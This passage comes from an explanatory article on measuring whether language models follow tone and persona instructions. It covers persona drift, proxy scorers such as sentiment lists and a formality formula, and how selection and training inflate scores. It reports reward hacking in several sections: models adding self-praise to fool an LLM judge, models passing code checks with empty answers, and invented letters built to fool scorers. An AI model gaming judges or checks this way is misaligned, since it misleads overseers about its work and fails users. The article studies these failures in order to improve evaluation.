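One study tested how the length of a conversation affected answers to hundreds of questions. A separate long conversation for every question would have cost too much, so the researchers saved each conversation, cut it at ten evenly spaced points from beginning to end, and asked the test questions at each point. A model might get the same question with no history, after 11 rounds and after 102, so any change in its answers should come from the history.

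An LLM judge also rated the responses from 1 to 5 for style, staying in the role and knowledge of the character's background. All three ratings declined as the conversations went on, and they declined more when the user made ordinary requests than when the user interviewed the character. A request for a recipe, unlike an interview question, doesn't direct the model back to its character, so the model may answer as it normally would.

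The models increasingly resembled the same models without a persona, rather than becoming erratic. Their answers to personality questions moved away from the character's known traits and towards the baseline. The researchers also used software to find word patterns that distinguished responses with a persona from those without one. By the end of the conversations, the software found 41% fewer such patterns.

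Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the drift occurs because the growing conversation history dilutes the effect of the persona description, and the model returns to its default behavior. Context length can't explain the drift, because even the longest conversations fit well within the models' context windows. Larger models drifted less, but the drift remained significant even in the largest ones tested.

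The check on the judge was fairly small. One of the researchers rated 250 items, and their ratings agreed with the judge's at a kappa of 0.65. Only 50 of the items were responses from the long conversations, and a researcher who knows what the study expects to find isn't an ideal rater. Still, a judge that always rated responses too highly would raise the early and late ratings alike, so this error wouldn't create a decline. The word patterns are stronger evidence of the decline because they show the same change without using the judge.

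As a model drifts from its persona, its other scores can improve. With no conversation history, models with a persona answered general questions worse than the baseline and were more likely to comply with harmful requests. Both gaps narrowed during the interviews as the characters faded. An evaluator who tracked only the quality of the answers might mistake this drift for better role-play.

Tests of a single response miss all of this because they measure the persona before it has had time to fade. Short conversations may miss most of it too. The persona-conditioning study stops after five turns, and PersonaArena can end a scene as soon as the character has revealed enough, so it tests whether a persona appears but gives little evidence of whether it lasts. A hundred rounds is an extreme test, though. It is longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real chats,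 so for most users the results at the first few cuts matter more than those at the last.

Returning to the model's usual manner is also a failure only if the persona instruction still applies. The system message in this study told the models to stay in character throughout. The officer's instruction to "write as a skeptical editor reviewing the draft" might apply to one response or to every response that afternoon. An evaluator has to decide which before counting a later, friendlier response as drift.

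An evaluator who wants the editor to review ten letters could use the plain draft to Ms Brandt as the first letter in one conversation and the tenth in another. If the response includes a question about "unclear" when the draft comes first but praise for the draft's clarity when it comes tenth, the persona has faded, even if both responses begin "As a skeptical editor".

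## What do sentiment classifiers, formality scorers and word lists measure?

Sentiment classifiers, formality scorers and word lists are proxy scorers, which measure something simpler than adherence to the instruction. They score the response without it, so a letter gets the same score whether the instruction was "be warm" or "be cheerful".

| Proxy scorer | How it works | What the score reflects |
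|---|---|---|
| Word list | adds up or counts listed words | how positive the vocabulary is, for example |
| Formality formula | counts nouns, verbs and other word classes | how little the text depends on its context |
| Trained classifier | estimates which of two labels fits | resemblance to the labeled examples |
| Trained regressor | predicts a graded rating | the rating people might give a similar text |

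### Sentiment and warmth

VADER, a widely used sentiment tool, uses a list of words that people rated from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive). It looks up each word in a text, adjusts the rating if the word follows a negation such as "not" or an intensifier such as "very", and adds up the ratings. It then rescales the total to between −1 and 1. LIWC, a tool from psychology, sorts words into categories such as positive emotion and reports the share of the text's words in each category.

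An invented word list can show how this works on the letters to Ms Brandt. Its scoring rule reverses a word's rating after "not" and leaves the total unadjusted.

| Letter | Words on the list | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Gushing letter | warmest +2, thanks +2, wonderful +3, loved +3, sadly −2, not successful −2, unclear −1, care +2 | +7 |
| Warm letter | sorry −1, good +2 | +1 |
| Formal letter | regrets −2, unable −1, support +2, not clear −1, welcome +2 | 0 |
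| Plain draft | not successful −2, unclear −1 | −3 |

The gushing letter scores highest by a wide margin. The warm letter's offer to go through the figures adds nothing to its score because none of the offer's words are on the list. The only word in that letter that counts as positive is "good", from the sentence about turning down good projects. The formal letter gets two points for the word "support", although the sentence containing it declines to give support.

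Kindness can even lower the score. Suppose the officer adds "I know this is a sad end to months of hard work" to the warm letter. If the list rates "sad" at −2 and "hard" at −1, the total falls from +1 to −2, below the formal letter. Now suppose she sends this callous note instead:

> Great news: we've chosen 12 wonderful winners! You aren't one of them. Enjoy your weekend!

With "great" and "wonderful" at +3 and "winners" and "enjoy" at +2, the callous note scores +10, the highest total of all.

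A trained sentiment classifier avoids some of these mistakes. It learns from texts that people have labeled positive or negative, such as product reviews, and can learn that turning down good projects is bad news. But it still measures only sentiment, so an accurate classifier should label the warm letter negative because it is a refusal.

Sentiment is partly a matter of content. Some researchers who study rewriting count turning "i like this screen" into "i hate this screen" as a change of style, along with making a sentence more formal. Lai and colleagues argue that the two tasks are inherently different, because changing the sentiment reverses the meaning, while changing the formality should preserve it. They compared original sentences with their rewrites, using measures trained to recognize meaning, and found much larger differences for sentiment than for formality. In the officer's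 case, the surest way to make the letter more positive would be to change the decision and give Ms Brandt the grant.

An evaluator can make the comparison fairer by scoring only letters that refuse the same application. Differences in sentiment then come from the letters' wording and what else they mention. But the letters in the table already meet this condition, and the gushing one still scores highest.

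### A formula for formality

Heylighen and Dewaele (1995), in *Measuring formality through word frequencies*, calculate formality from the kinds of words in a text:

$$F = \frac{\text{nouns} + \text{adjectives} + \text{prepositions} + \text{articles} - \text{pronouns} - \text{verbs} - \text{adverbs} - \text{interjections} + 100}{2}$$

Each term is a percentage of all the words in the text, so the score runs from 0 to 100. A program called a part-of-speech tagger labels each word, and the formula is applied to the percentages of words with each label.

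The formal letter ends with "You are welcome to submit a revised application in March". Of its ten words, two are nouns ("application", "March"), two are adjectives ("welcome", "revised"), one is a preposition and one is an article. There is also one pronoun and there are two verbs, while "to" doesn't count either way. The score is

$$F = \frac{20 + 20 + 10 + 10 - 10 - 20 + 100}{2} = 65.$$

The warm letter makes the same invitation with "If you want to try again in March, ring me first and we'll go through the figures together". This sentence has 19 words, counting "we'll" as two. Two nouns, two prepositions and an article make up 26.3% of the words, and three pronouns, five verbs and three adverbs make up 57.9%. The sentence's score is (26.3 − 57.9 + 100) / 2, or about 34.

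So far the formula agrees with what most readers would say. But this text gets the maximum score:

> March Committee budget application panel village speech

All seven words are nouns, so F is (100 + 100) / 2 = 100. The formula has no term for grammar or sense.

The formality score can also be misleading for readable sentences. "We regret that we cannot assist you" would suit an official letter, but it scores about 6 because it consists almost entirely of pronouns and verbs. "Lousy budget, zero chance of cash from the panel" scores 94 even though it is rude.

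The idea behind the formula is more sensible than these examples suggest. In *Variation in the contextuality of language* (2002), Heylighen and Dewaele define context as everything outside an expression that is needed to interpret it unambiguously. A reader can't tell who "me" refers to in "ring me first" without knowing who wrote the letter, but needs less context to understand "the Committee". Pronouns, verbs and adverbs tend to rely on context more than nouns and adjectives, so the proportions of these word classes give a rough estimate of how much a text depends on context.

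Heylighen and Dewaele, in *Formality of language*, call this avoidance of ambiguity "deep" formality and argue that "surface" formality gets most of its features from it. An officer who asks a model to "sound formal", however, may mostly want surface formality, meaning no slang, a polite distance and the phrases people expect from an institution. The sentence with "regret" has all of these and still scores about 6.

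The formula works better on longer texts. Heylighen and Dewaele warn that a sample probably needs a few hundred words for the score to be even minimally reliable, and they would compute it for single sentences only as an illustration. The documentation for *formality*, a software function that calculates the score, quotes their warning.

This is partly because moving one word from the plus side to the minus side lowers the score of an $N$-word text by $100/N$ points. If a tagger labels "revised" as a verb rather than an adjective, the formal sentence's score drops from 65 to 55. The same change would lower the score by less than two points in a 60-word letter and by a third of a point in a 300-word text.

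With enough text, the formality score separates broad types of speech and writing. In Heylighen and Dewaele's Dutch samples, speech scored between 38.7 and 44.1, novels 52.5, scientific texts 65.7 and newspapers 68.1. This is reasonable evidence that the formula tracks large differences in register, but not that it can rank two letters from the same foundation.

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless uses the formula to test how well language models rewrite texts on request. Its 8,303 original texts came from news, novels, Reddit posts and TV synopses, and the middle 95% scored between 40.4 and 69.1. The paper rescales that range to run from 0 to 1 and compares the requested change with the change the model made. "Slightly more formal" meant an increase of less than 0.2 (about 6 points on the original scale), and "much more formal"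 meant more than 0.5 (about 14 points).

This gives "slightly" a precise meaning, but users may mean something else by it. Chang and colleagues accept that models may not be calibrated to these words, and they don't claim that the formula is an authoritative measure of formality. Some of their texts were also short. The middle 95% ranged from 78 to 1,509 words, and in a 78-word text, a "slight" change could appear just because the tagger labeled five words differently.

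To check the formula, Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B which version of each text was more formal. Its answers matched the formula on 73.3% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The mismatches don't show which was wrong, but some were probably the model's errors, because its answers matched the word count on only 84.1% of pairs when it was asked which version was more verbose.

Other researchers start from people's judgments. *Formality in mediated and non-mediated discourse* argues that formality depends on how people interpret form and meaning, so an automatic measure needs a definition informed by human judgment. *A New Measure of Text Formality* tested earlier metrics on 1,158 texts by Mao Zedong, including telegrams, speeches and official documents. A model that combined features of language, discourse and psychology matched human judgments better than those metrics. One author's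 political writings are a narrow sample, but the result suggests that word classes leave out much of what people notice when they judge formality.

### Learning formality from examples

A trained classifier learns from labeled examples instead of using a formula someone wrote. Researchers train a language model such as BERT on thousands of sentences labeled "formal" or "informal" until its outputs match the labels. The model can then estimate the probability that a new sentence would be labeled "formal". Evaluators usually convert this probability to a yes or no and report the share of responses that pass.

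A regressor can use the same underlying model, but it learns from graded ratings and outputs a number. One common source of ratings is a set of about 5,000 sentences from the question-and-answer forum Yahoo Answers. Pavlick and Tetreault published it in 2016 with human ratings from −3 (very informal) to +3 (very formal). A regressor trained on these ratings might give the warm letter 0.5 and the formal letter 2, while a classifier could label both "formal".

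Most formality classifiers are trained on GYAFC (Grammarly's Yahoo Answers Formality Corpus). Rao and Tetreault, who introduced it in *Dear Sir or Madam, May I Introduce the GYAFC Dataset* (2018), drew on the two Yahoo Answers sections with the most informal sentences, entertainment and music, and family and relationships. They excluded questions, sentences with web links, and anything shorter than 5 words or longer than 25. Paid workers then rewrote the informal sentences formally, which produced about 110,000 pairs. In one pair, "I'd say it is punk though" becomes "However, I do believe it to be punk".

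In one test on the entertainment section, the rewrites labeled "formal" were closer to neutral than to somewhat formal. People gave them an average rating of 0.38, where 0 means "neutral" and 1 means "somewhat formal", and gave the original sentences −1.23. The classifier therefore learns to separate sloppy forum posts from fairly neutral prose, which is different from telling the warm letter from the formal one.

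Rao and Tetreault also examined 50 of the rewrites. They found new phrasing in 47%, corrected capital letters in 46% and altered punctuation in 40%, but expanded contractions in only 12%. A classifier trained on such pairs could learn to treat correct capitals and punctuation as signs of formality. Chat models usually get both right in casual and formal writing alike, so these signs would do little to distinguish the two, and the classifier might rate the warm letter as formal because its capitals and punctuation are correct.

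### Do trained scorers agree with people?

Briakou, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Evaluation Metrics for Style Transfer*, reviewed 23 papers about systems that make text more or less formal. Most of the papers measured style with a binary classifier. The classifiers typically labeled 80–90% of GYAFC's test sentences correctly, but by the researchers' count, 59% of the time they failed to pick the system that human raters thought best.

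That figure may be less serious than it sounds. Only about half of the papers compared the two verdicts on style, and choosing a different winner matters little when the leading systems are almost equal. In Rao and Tetreault's paper, for instance, human raters gave the top two systems 0.05 and 0.02 for formality, and the automatic scorer gave them 0.07 and 0.10. The scorer picked a different winner, but the human ratings differed by only 0.03 on a scale from −3 to +3.

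Briakou and colleagues found better evidence of a problem in a further test, which compared a classifier's labels with human ratings of sentences that real systems had produced. The classifier did well on very formal and very informal sentences but worse towards the middle of the scale, where most of the systems' output was. Its test accuracy had been measured on human-written sentences, which were easier to tell apart. It also leaned towards the label "formal" on Portuguese, French and Italian.

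Briakou and colleagues recommend regressors because these are designed to capture degrees of formality. Their best regressor's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.67 with human ratings in English, and between 0.59 and 0.72 in the other three languages. This supports using a regressor but doesn't show that it fits human ratings better than a classifier does, because Briakou and colleagues didn't report the same correlation for their classifiers.

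Lai and colleagues trained one formality classifier on GYAFC, and a regressor and a second classifier on Pavlick and Tetreault's rated sentences. The second classifier treated sentences rated up to +1 as informal and the rest as formal. They then compared all three scorers with human ratings of rewrites by eight systems.

| Scorer | Test accuracy | Correlation across eight systems | Kendall correlation, single sentences |
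|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on GYAFC | 94.4% | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Classifier trained on rated sentences | 58.6% | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| Regressor trained on rated sentences | – | 0.93 | 0.33 |

A classifier that labeled 58.6% of its test items correctly ranked rewrites almost as well as one that labeled 94.4% correctly. Accuracy, unlike ranking, depends on where a classifier draws the line between formal and informal. With the cutoff at +1, even GYAFC's formal rewrites, which average 0.38, would mostly count as informal. But the weaker classifier isn't a good substitute. Its Pearson correlation, which also reflects how far apart the scores are, was 0.33 on single sentences, compared with 0.67 for the GYAFC classifier.

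The GYAFC classifier had an advantage in this comparison because the sentences the systems rewrote also came from GYAFC. A fairer test of the two methods compares the regressor with the classifier trained on the same ratings. They tied across systems, and the classifier did slightly better on single sentences. Lai and colleagues also found that the regressor did worse when they compared only the best systems.

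On this evidence, graded scores alone are not a reason to assume that a regressor is better. A classifier's probability is also graded, unless the evaluator converts it to a yes or no. The match between the training examples and the texts to be scored probably matters at least as much as the choice of method.

A formality scorer can become much less accurate on text that differs only modestly from its training data. Rao and Tetreault trained a scorer on Pavlick and Tetreault's sentences, and its scores correlated at 0.68 with human ratings of similar sentences. On sentences from the two GYAFC sections, the correlation fell to 0.39 and 0.38, although all the material came from the same forum. Retraining on 5,000 newly rated sentences from each section raised it to 0.56 and 0.51, so at least part of the drop came from the change of material. Retraining didn't recover the whole loss, and the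 new sentences may have been harder to rank.

### From short sentences to whole responses

A chat model's response differs far more from GYAFC than the forum's sections differ from one another. The sentences in GYAFC average about 12 words, whereas even a short letter to Ms Brandt has four or five sentences and a greeting. Many responses run to several hundred words and include headings and lists, which individual forum sentences lack. An accuracy of 94.4% on short sentences is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on whole responses.

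One workaround is to score each sentence and take the average. Suppose the formal letter ended with "Cheers, and better luck next time!" A classifier might give the four formal sentences a probability of 0.95 each and the last one 0.05. The average is 0.77, so the letter passes as formal, but Ms Brandt would probably remember the last line. Reporting the lowest score as well would catch this slip, but it would also fail good letters whenever the classifier misjudged one sentence, which is more likely in longer letters.

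The alternative is to give the classifier the whole letter at once. It could then use information about how the sentences fit together, but it never had to do so during training. It may respond mainly to the share of sentences that look formal, or to the opening. The only way to find out is to compare its scores with human ratings of whole responses.

A newer underlying model may help a scorer handle text that differs from its training material. Briakou and colleagues trained their English regressor on Pavlick and Tetreault's ratings, and it reached 0.67 on system outputs from GYAFC. Rao and Tetreault's older scorer reached 0.47 and 0.45 on outputs of this kind, even after retraining on the right sections of the forum. Both tests used single sentences, so the gain doesn't show that a newer classifier can handle a page of text.

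Two recent studies measure formality without this kind of classifier. Chang and colleagues use the formula, while *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) has an LLM judge score how models finish sentences such as "She believes the new restaurant downtown". Neither method fully solves the problem of length, because the formula is unreliable on short texts and the judge was tested on brief completions.

### When a proxy is good enough

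Proxy scorers are cheap to run. An evaluator can apply a word list or the formula to 100,000 letters on an ordinary computer, and a small classifier doesn't cost much more. Having human raters score that many letters isn't feasible, and using an LLM judge may be expensive.

The formula also gives the same text the same score every time, provided the evaluator keeps the same tagger. An LLM judge's scores can change with the wording of its prompt. *A Universal Vibe?* tested this by scoring the same 120 texts with three versions of a prompt about formality. Scores from different versions correlated at 0.77 to 0.94, which is fairly stable, but for 11% of the texts they varied by at least 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

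A formula's score is also easier to explain, which is partly why Chang and colleagues chose rules over a trained scorer. If an LLM judge gives a rewrite a low score, either the rewrite or the judge may be at fault. With the formula, anyone can count the nouns and see what lowered the score. The officer could likewise see that "sad" and "hard" took three points off her letter's score, and decide to ignore the result.

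Proxies are most useful for detecting large differences and comparing averages. The GYAFC classifier's scores had a correlation with human ratings of 0.67 for single sentences, but 0.97 for the eight systems when scores were averaged over 80 sentences per system. Part of that increase probably came from the large differences between the systems, since the correlation dropped when Lai and colleagues compared only the most similar ones.

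The foundation could use the formula to compare 200 refusal letters generated with the instruction "sound formal" and 200 generated without it for the same applicants. Each set would contain about 12,000 words, far more than the few hundred the formula needs. If the average score were 66 with the instruction and 55 without it, the instruction would clearly have changed how the model writes. This wouldn't show that any particular letter was suitably formal, and readers might find the new letters merely stiff.

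Averaging doesn't remove errors that point in the same direction. If "sound formal" makes the model pack its sentences with nouns, all 200 letters score higher for it. Comparing letters about the same applications at least keeps topic from affecting the result. A letter about accounting rules may contain more nouns than one about folk songs, even when both are in the same register.

For warmth, a sentiment score can help decide which letters a person should read first. A very low score might come from an insult or from sincere sympathy, and someone at the foundation can tell which in a few seconds. A very high score in a batch of refusals is also worth checking, because the letter may be callous. This works as long as nobody has used the same score to train the model or choose its letters.

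## How are these measures gamed?

Gaming a measure means raising its score without improving the quality the score stands for. Every proxy scorer can be gamed, because a letter can score highly through the proxy's errors as well as by being warm. In a batch of ordinary letters, some errors raise scores and others lower them. But if the foundation keeps only the letter with the highest score, it tends to pick one that the proxy scored too high, and a model trained on the score can learn to write such letters every time.

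### What selection does to a score

Suppose an assistant writes 100 letters to Ms Brandt and a program keeps the one with the highest sentiment score. Put the scores ($P$) and the letters' true warmth ($A$) on scales with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the two are jointly normal with a correlation of $\rho$, then

$$A = \rho P + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,E,$$

where $E$ is the part of warmth that the proxy misses. $E$ averages 0 and is independent of $P$, so choosing a letter for its high $P$ does nothing to raise $E$. The chosen letter's expected warmth is therefore $\rho$ times its expected score.

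The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.5, the chosen letter's warmth is only about 1.25 above the mean. The gap widens as the program chooses from more letters:

| Letters to choose from | Score of the chosen letter | Its warmth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
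| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.62 |

The chosen letter is still warmer than an average one, but its score overestimates its warmth. Selection also makes the score less informative. If the program repeats the procedure for many applicants, the correlation between score and warmth among the chosen letters is only about 0.24, because their scores are all high and similar while their warmth still varies widely. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the proxy's error is normally distributed, this correlation approaches zero only very slowly as selection gets stricter.

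### When the gain vanishes

The result depends on very large errors being extremely rare. Suppose instead that 2% of the letters contain a burst of endearments, which adds enough points that they always beat the others, and that everything else stays the same. The chance that at least one letter contains a burst is 18% among 10 letters and 87% among 100. The chosen letter's expected warmth is 0.63 with 10 letters but 0.40 with 100, so choosing from more letters produces a worse one on average.

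With 1,000 letters, the gain would recover, because the program could choose among about 20 letters with bursts. It may not recover if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. In that case, the largest errors keep growing with the size of the batch, and the top score increasingly reflects error alone.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) simulates this kind of selection with up to 512 candidates. With normal errors, the true quality of the chosen response kept rising as candidates were added. With strongly heavy-tailed errors, it rose and then fell at all six correlations tested. A higher correlation weakened the fall but didn't prevent it. In simulations where the typical size of the error varied between responses, selection could do worse than picking at random.

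Training can make gaming worse than selection does, because a program that picks from 100 letters is limited to what the model already writes, while training changes what it writes. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a class of moderately heavy-tailed scores, picking the best of several responses avoids a severe failure that can occur in training, even when the training penalizes the model for moving far from its original behavior. That failure requires heavy tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, stricter selection raises quality without limit.

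These results concern mathematical models and don't establish how tone scorers' errors are distributed. An unadjusted word list could easily produce very large errors, because a letter that repeats "wonderful" 100 times gains 300 points. A capped score can also be gamed, since a string of nouns can reach the formality formula's maximum of 100.

### Three letters that fool a scorer

To raise the score on the invented word list, someone could add endearments to the plain draft:

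> Dearest Ms Brandt, your application, darling, for a grant to record the speech of three fishing villages was not successful. We received 140 lovely applications and funded 12. The panel found the second-year budget unclear, sweetheart. You may apply again in March.

If the list rates "dearest", "darling", "lovely" and "sweetheart" at +3 each, the total rises from −3 to +9, while the warm letter scores +1. Ms Brandt would probably find the endearing letter creepy or mocking, and it gives her no more help than the plain draft.

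The formality formula rewards nouns, so the next rewrite turns every verb into one:

> Dear Ms Brandt, Rejection of the application for a grant for speech documentation in three fishing villages. Receipt of 140 applications; provision of funds for 12. Panel identification of a lack of clarity in the second-year budget. Possibility of application resubmission in March.

This noun-heavy letter scores about 97, and the formal letter about 64. The noun-heavy letter may sound official to some readers, but it has no complete sentences, and Ms Brandt has to work out who rejected what. A rater who wanted a formal letter would be unlikely to accept it.

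A persona is easy to fake for a scorer that looks for statements about the role:

> As a skeptical editor, I doubt everything I read. This letter is clear, polite and complete, and I'd send it as it is.

A search for "skeptical", "editor" and "doubt" finds all three words. The officer would notice that the editor has no objections, but the declaration might still impress an LLM judge, as the announcing note could.

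### Documented cases

One of the simplest cases comes from research on changing the sentiment of restaurant and shop reviews, where many researchers scored systems by BLEU overlap with human-written rewrites. Pang and Gimpel (2018), in *Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics and Learning Criteria for Non-Parallel Textual Transfer*, scored 1,000 review sentences without rewriting them. These sentences got a BLEU score of 31.4, higher than the 22.5 of the best system in the comparison.

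Copying the original sentence unchanged can score well on BLEU because a good rewrite keeps most of the original words. Changing "i like this screen" to "i hate this screen" replaces one word in four, so the original overlaps heavily with the correct answer. A sentiment classifier detects the failure, since it classified only 2.4% of the untouched sentences as having the requested sentiment. The case shows that copying could beat every system on BLEU, but not that anyone had submitted copies to win.

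OpenAI trained a model to produce text that a sentiment scorer rated as positive. Whatever the prompt, the model's stories reportedly ended up at a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. A plausible explanation is that the scorer gave weddings higher scores than other happy events.

The evidence for this is thin. The account, published in 2022, is second-hand. Its writer was roughly retelling what Paul Christiano remembered from his time at OpenAI. It includes no transcripts or scores, and the prompts all came from a collection of fiction. OpenAI did publish outputs from a different model that it had trained too hard, a summarizer rewarded by a model of human preferences. Those summaries follow one template and share misspellings such as "postponees". These outputs make the wedding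 story believable but don't confirm it.

The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes a more controlled experiment. Researchers used a large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then trained a language model to score well on one of the smaller models and scored its output with both reward models. The smaller model's scores kept climbing, while the large model's scores rose, peaked and fell, so an evaluator who saw only the smaller model's scores wouldn't have known when to stop training. Among the smaller models, bigger ones led to a later and gentler decline.

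Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, trace such failures to flaws in a scorer's training examples. They trained scorers on flawed data, then trained small text generators to raise the scores. The last column of the table adds a comparable flaw in a scorer for warmth.

| Flaw in the scorer's examples | What the generator did | Comparable flaw for warmth |
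|---|---|---|
| 0.05% were invalid Sudoku grids labeled valid, all ending in 7 | about 85% of its grids ended in 7, and under 15% were valid | raters passed a few gushing letters by mistake |
| 98.3% of ellipses were in passages without errors | over three-quarters of its translations contained an ellipsis | nearly every letter with "I'm sorry" happened to be warm |
| no summary was shorter than 7 tokens (words or parts of words) | over 90% of its summaries had at most 2 tokens | no letter consisted only of "Sorry!" |

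The Sudoku scorer was 99.3% accurate on ordinary test examples, but so few of them ended in 7 that the test barely measured its accuracy on such grids. It accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers tried. Training then made this rare ending the usual one, and the average reward rose above 0.8 while most of the grids were wrong.

The researchers planted the Sudoku flaw, but the ellipses came from real expert annotations of translations. In other runs, the translation model overused the word "conduct", which was also rare and nearly always appeared in passages marked as correct. Banning one such word might not help for long, since Pang and colleagues suspect the model would start overusing another.

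They also tried penalizing the generator for moving away from its original behavior. In a separate translation experiment, the output became repetitive even under a large penalty. Collecting new human ratings of the generator's latest output works better but is expensive. The experiments used small, specialized models. They show that gaming can happen under reasonable settings, but they don't measure how often it does.

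### Can a model game an LLM judge?

An LLM judge reads the whole response, so a list of nouns is unlikely to fool it, but the response's claims about itself can. When He and colleagues trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow instructions, an LLM judge checked each response against a checklist, and the model got a reward only if the judge answered "yes" to every item. Early in the project, the model started adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, and some of these misled the judge.

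In one example, a teacher wanted jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. The model followed its jokes with notes in brackets explaining which requirements they met, then a paragraph assuring the teacher that the whole set complied. It then revised one joke and repeated the set several times.

Another prompt asked for a birthday invitation in the voice of a friendly dragon, with only five exclamation points. The model wrote the invitation, counted its exclamation points and produced one "final" version after another. The response lost the dragon's voice among the revisions, and a parent would have had to search through it for the invitation.

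To counter gaming, He et al. trained the judge on verdicts from human experts, which raised its F1 against human labels from 0.515 to 0.728. They also added two items to every checklist: whether the response was free of odd material, such as long self-evaluations, and whether it was complete rather than cut off. They report that the added items fully solved the problem in their experiments.

The published evidence for that claim consists of individual examples, with no count of how often self-praise appeared before or after. Even the better examples have flaws. The dragon invitation written under the trained judge has no self-evaluation, but it contains ten exclamation points. The trained judge seems to have removed the reward for self-praise without making the model follow every instruction.

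The new items also target only the kind of gaming that He and colleagues had noticed. They would catch a letter to Ms Brandt that ended with "This letter is warm and meets all requirements", but probably not the editor who announces skepticism and then approves the draft, because a declaration made in character looks like part of the role. A checklist item about declarations would help, but someone would have to notice the problem before adding it.

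In a newer paper, *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, researchers trained Tülu 3 8B, an open model, on rewards computed by code plus a bonus for a high quality rating from a stronger LLM. Its responses then averaged 5.43 out of 10 for quality, the highest of the three methods compared. But on FollowBench, the trained model met every constraint in 63.3% of cases, down from 65.3% before training.

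The quality ratings came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a different LLM from the judge that gave the reward, but both used the same prompt. The trained model may therefore have learned to score well with that prompt rather than to follow instructions better. This is a reason to distrust an improvement measured with the training prompt, but it doesn't prove gaming, since the trained model's pass rate on AdvancedIF rose slightly, from 27.7% to 28.9%.

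### Do checks by code escape the problem?

Code doesn't fall for flattery, and its verdicts on a word limit are reliable. But suppose the officer's only checkable requirements are that the letter has fewer than 60 words and includes "March". A model could return this:

> March.

The code would correctly pass the response because it meets both requirements. But the user also asked for a warm letter, and the response fails that request, which the code did not check.

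Similar responses occur in real evaluations. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* compares current models' answers to the same request with and without a checkable constraint from IFBench. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request scored 9.33 out of 10 for quality. When it also had to include exactly five numbers, it returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which passed the check but scored 2.00 for quality. Across the models tested, those that satisfied more constraints tended to write worse answers.

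That pattern shows a gap in the evaluation, but it doesn't prove that training on the checks caused the poor answers, because the models differ in many other ways. Better evidence comes from five model setups that the researchers trained themselves, using the results of the code checks as the reward. The average share of constraints met on IFBench rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but answer quality fell in all five setups, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

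An LLM judge rated the quality and may have scored short answers too low, but the examples suggest that the decline was real. When asked to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times, one trained model replied with the single word "config". Before training, the same model had given a proper explanation that also passed the check. Overall, quality fell by 1.26 points in cases where the response had already passed before training, so the decline can't be explained only by models meeting constraints they had previously failed.

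The training also hurt performance on requirements that the code didn't check. On ComplexBench, scores for semantic constraints fell in all five setups, while scores for format, the closest match to the training checks, rose in four. The benchmark results don't isolate tone, but tone is vulnerable in the same way. If training doesn't reward warmth, nothing in it preserves a warm tone when abrupt answers pass the checks more easily.

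The researchers then tried to protect quality by rewarding answers to which the original model assigned a high probability given the request alone. One model gamed this reward too, by writing repetitive, highly predictable text. Its average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and its quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

The proposed solution gives a fixed bonus only when the likelihood falls within a range set by two of the original model's own responses, and no reward above it. With this method, the five setups met 34.6% of constraints on average, and quality stayed at 4.59. The gain in constraints met is less than half as large as before, but answer quality no longer drops.

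### Inflation without an attempt to cheat

In most of these cases, somebody deliberately trained a model or chose its output to raise a score. They were not necessarily trying to cheat, and presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted a model that kept writing about weddings. A score can also be inflated by accident in an ordinary evaluation, where nobody trains on it.

Suppose the foundation tries 20 wordings of "be warm", scores 25 letters for each and keeps the wording with the highest average. If single scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, each average has a standard error of 0.6. If all 20 wordings are equally good, the highest average is expected to be 1.87 standard errors, or about 1.1 points, above the true value.

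Scoring the winning wording on new letters removes this kind of inflation, because the luck doesn't carry over, but not the errors the wording itself causes. If "be warm and affectionate" makes the model write "darling" in every letter, the new letters will score just as highly.

A system can also score well because of a trait that happens to suit the measure. Pang and Gimpel's comparison includes two earlier systems by the same researchers. One produced the requested sentiment in 79.2% of sentences and scored 7.6 on BLEU. The other produced it in only 9.5% but scored 15.4, probably because it kept more of the original wording. Nothing suggests that its builders were trying to exploit BLEU.

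Luck and habit can both affect comparisons of systems, because researchers usually highlight the winner. In the formality papers that Briakou and colleagues reviewed, automatic and human evaluations disagreed about the best system in 40% of the comparisons that used both. That figure combines style, meaning, fluency and overall quality, and near-ties probably account for some of the disagreements.

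Whether inflation is accidental or deliberate affects how far an evaluator can rely on earlier checks of a proxy. If 20 wordings all produce fairly ordinary letters, a correlation measured on ordinary letters is still a reasonable guide to the proxy's accuracy. After a model has trained on the score, its letters may differ greatly from those in the earlier check, so the evaluator needs new human ratings to know whether the proxy is still accurate.

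## Does adherence cost accuracy or content?

A letter can become warmer by becoming less clear about the bad news. Suppose the officer's assistant answers "be warm" with this blurred letter:

> Dear Ms Brandt, Thank you for telling us about the three villages. We can see how much this work means to you, and it means a lot to us too. With 140 applications, we could only start with 12. Your second-year budget needs another look, so let's talk in March and see where we can go from here.

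The blurred letter never says that the foundation has turned her down, and Ms Brandt could reasonably think she is on a waiting list. Raters who consider only warmth might still prefer it to the warm letter, which says "we can't fund your recordings" in its first sentence. Whether an adherence score should account for this omission depends partly on how often warmth makes a response less accurate or complete, and researchers disagree about that.

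### Models trained to be warm

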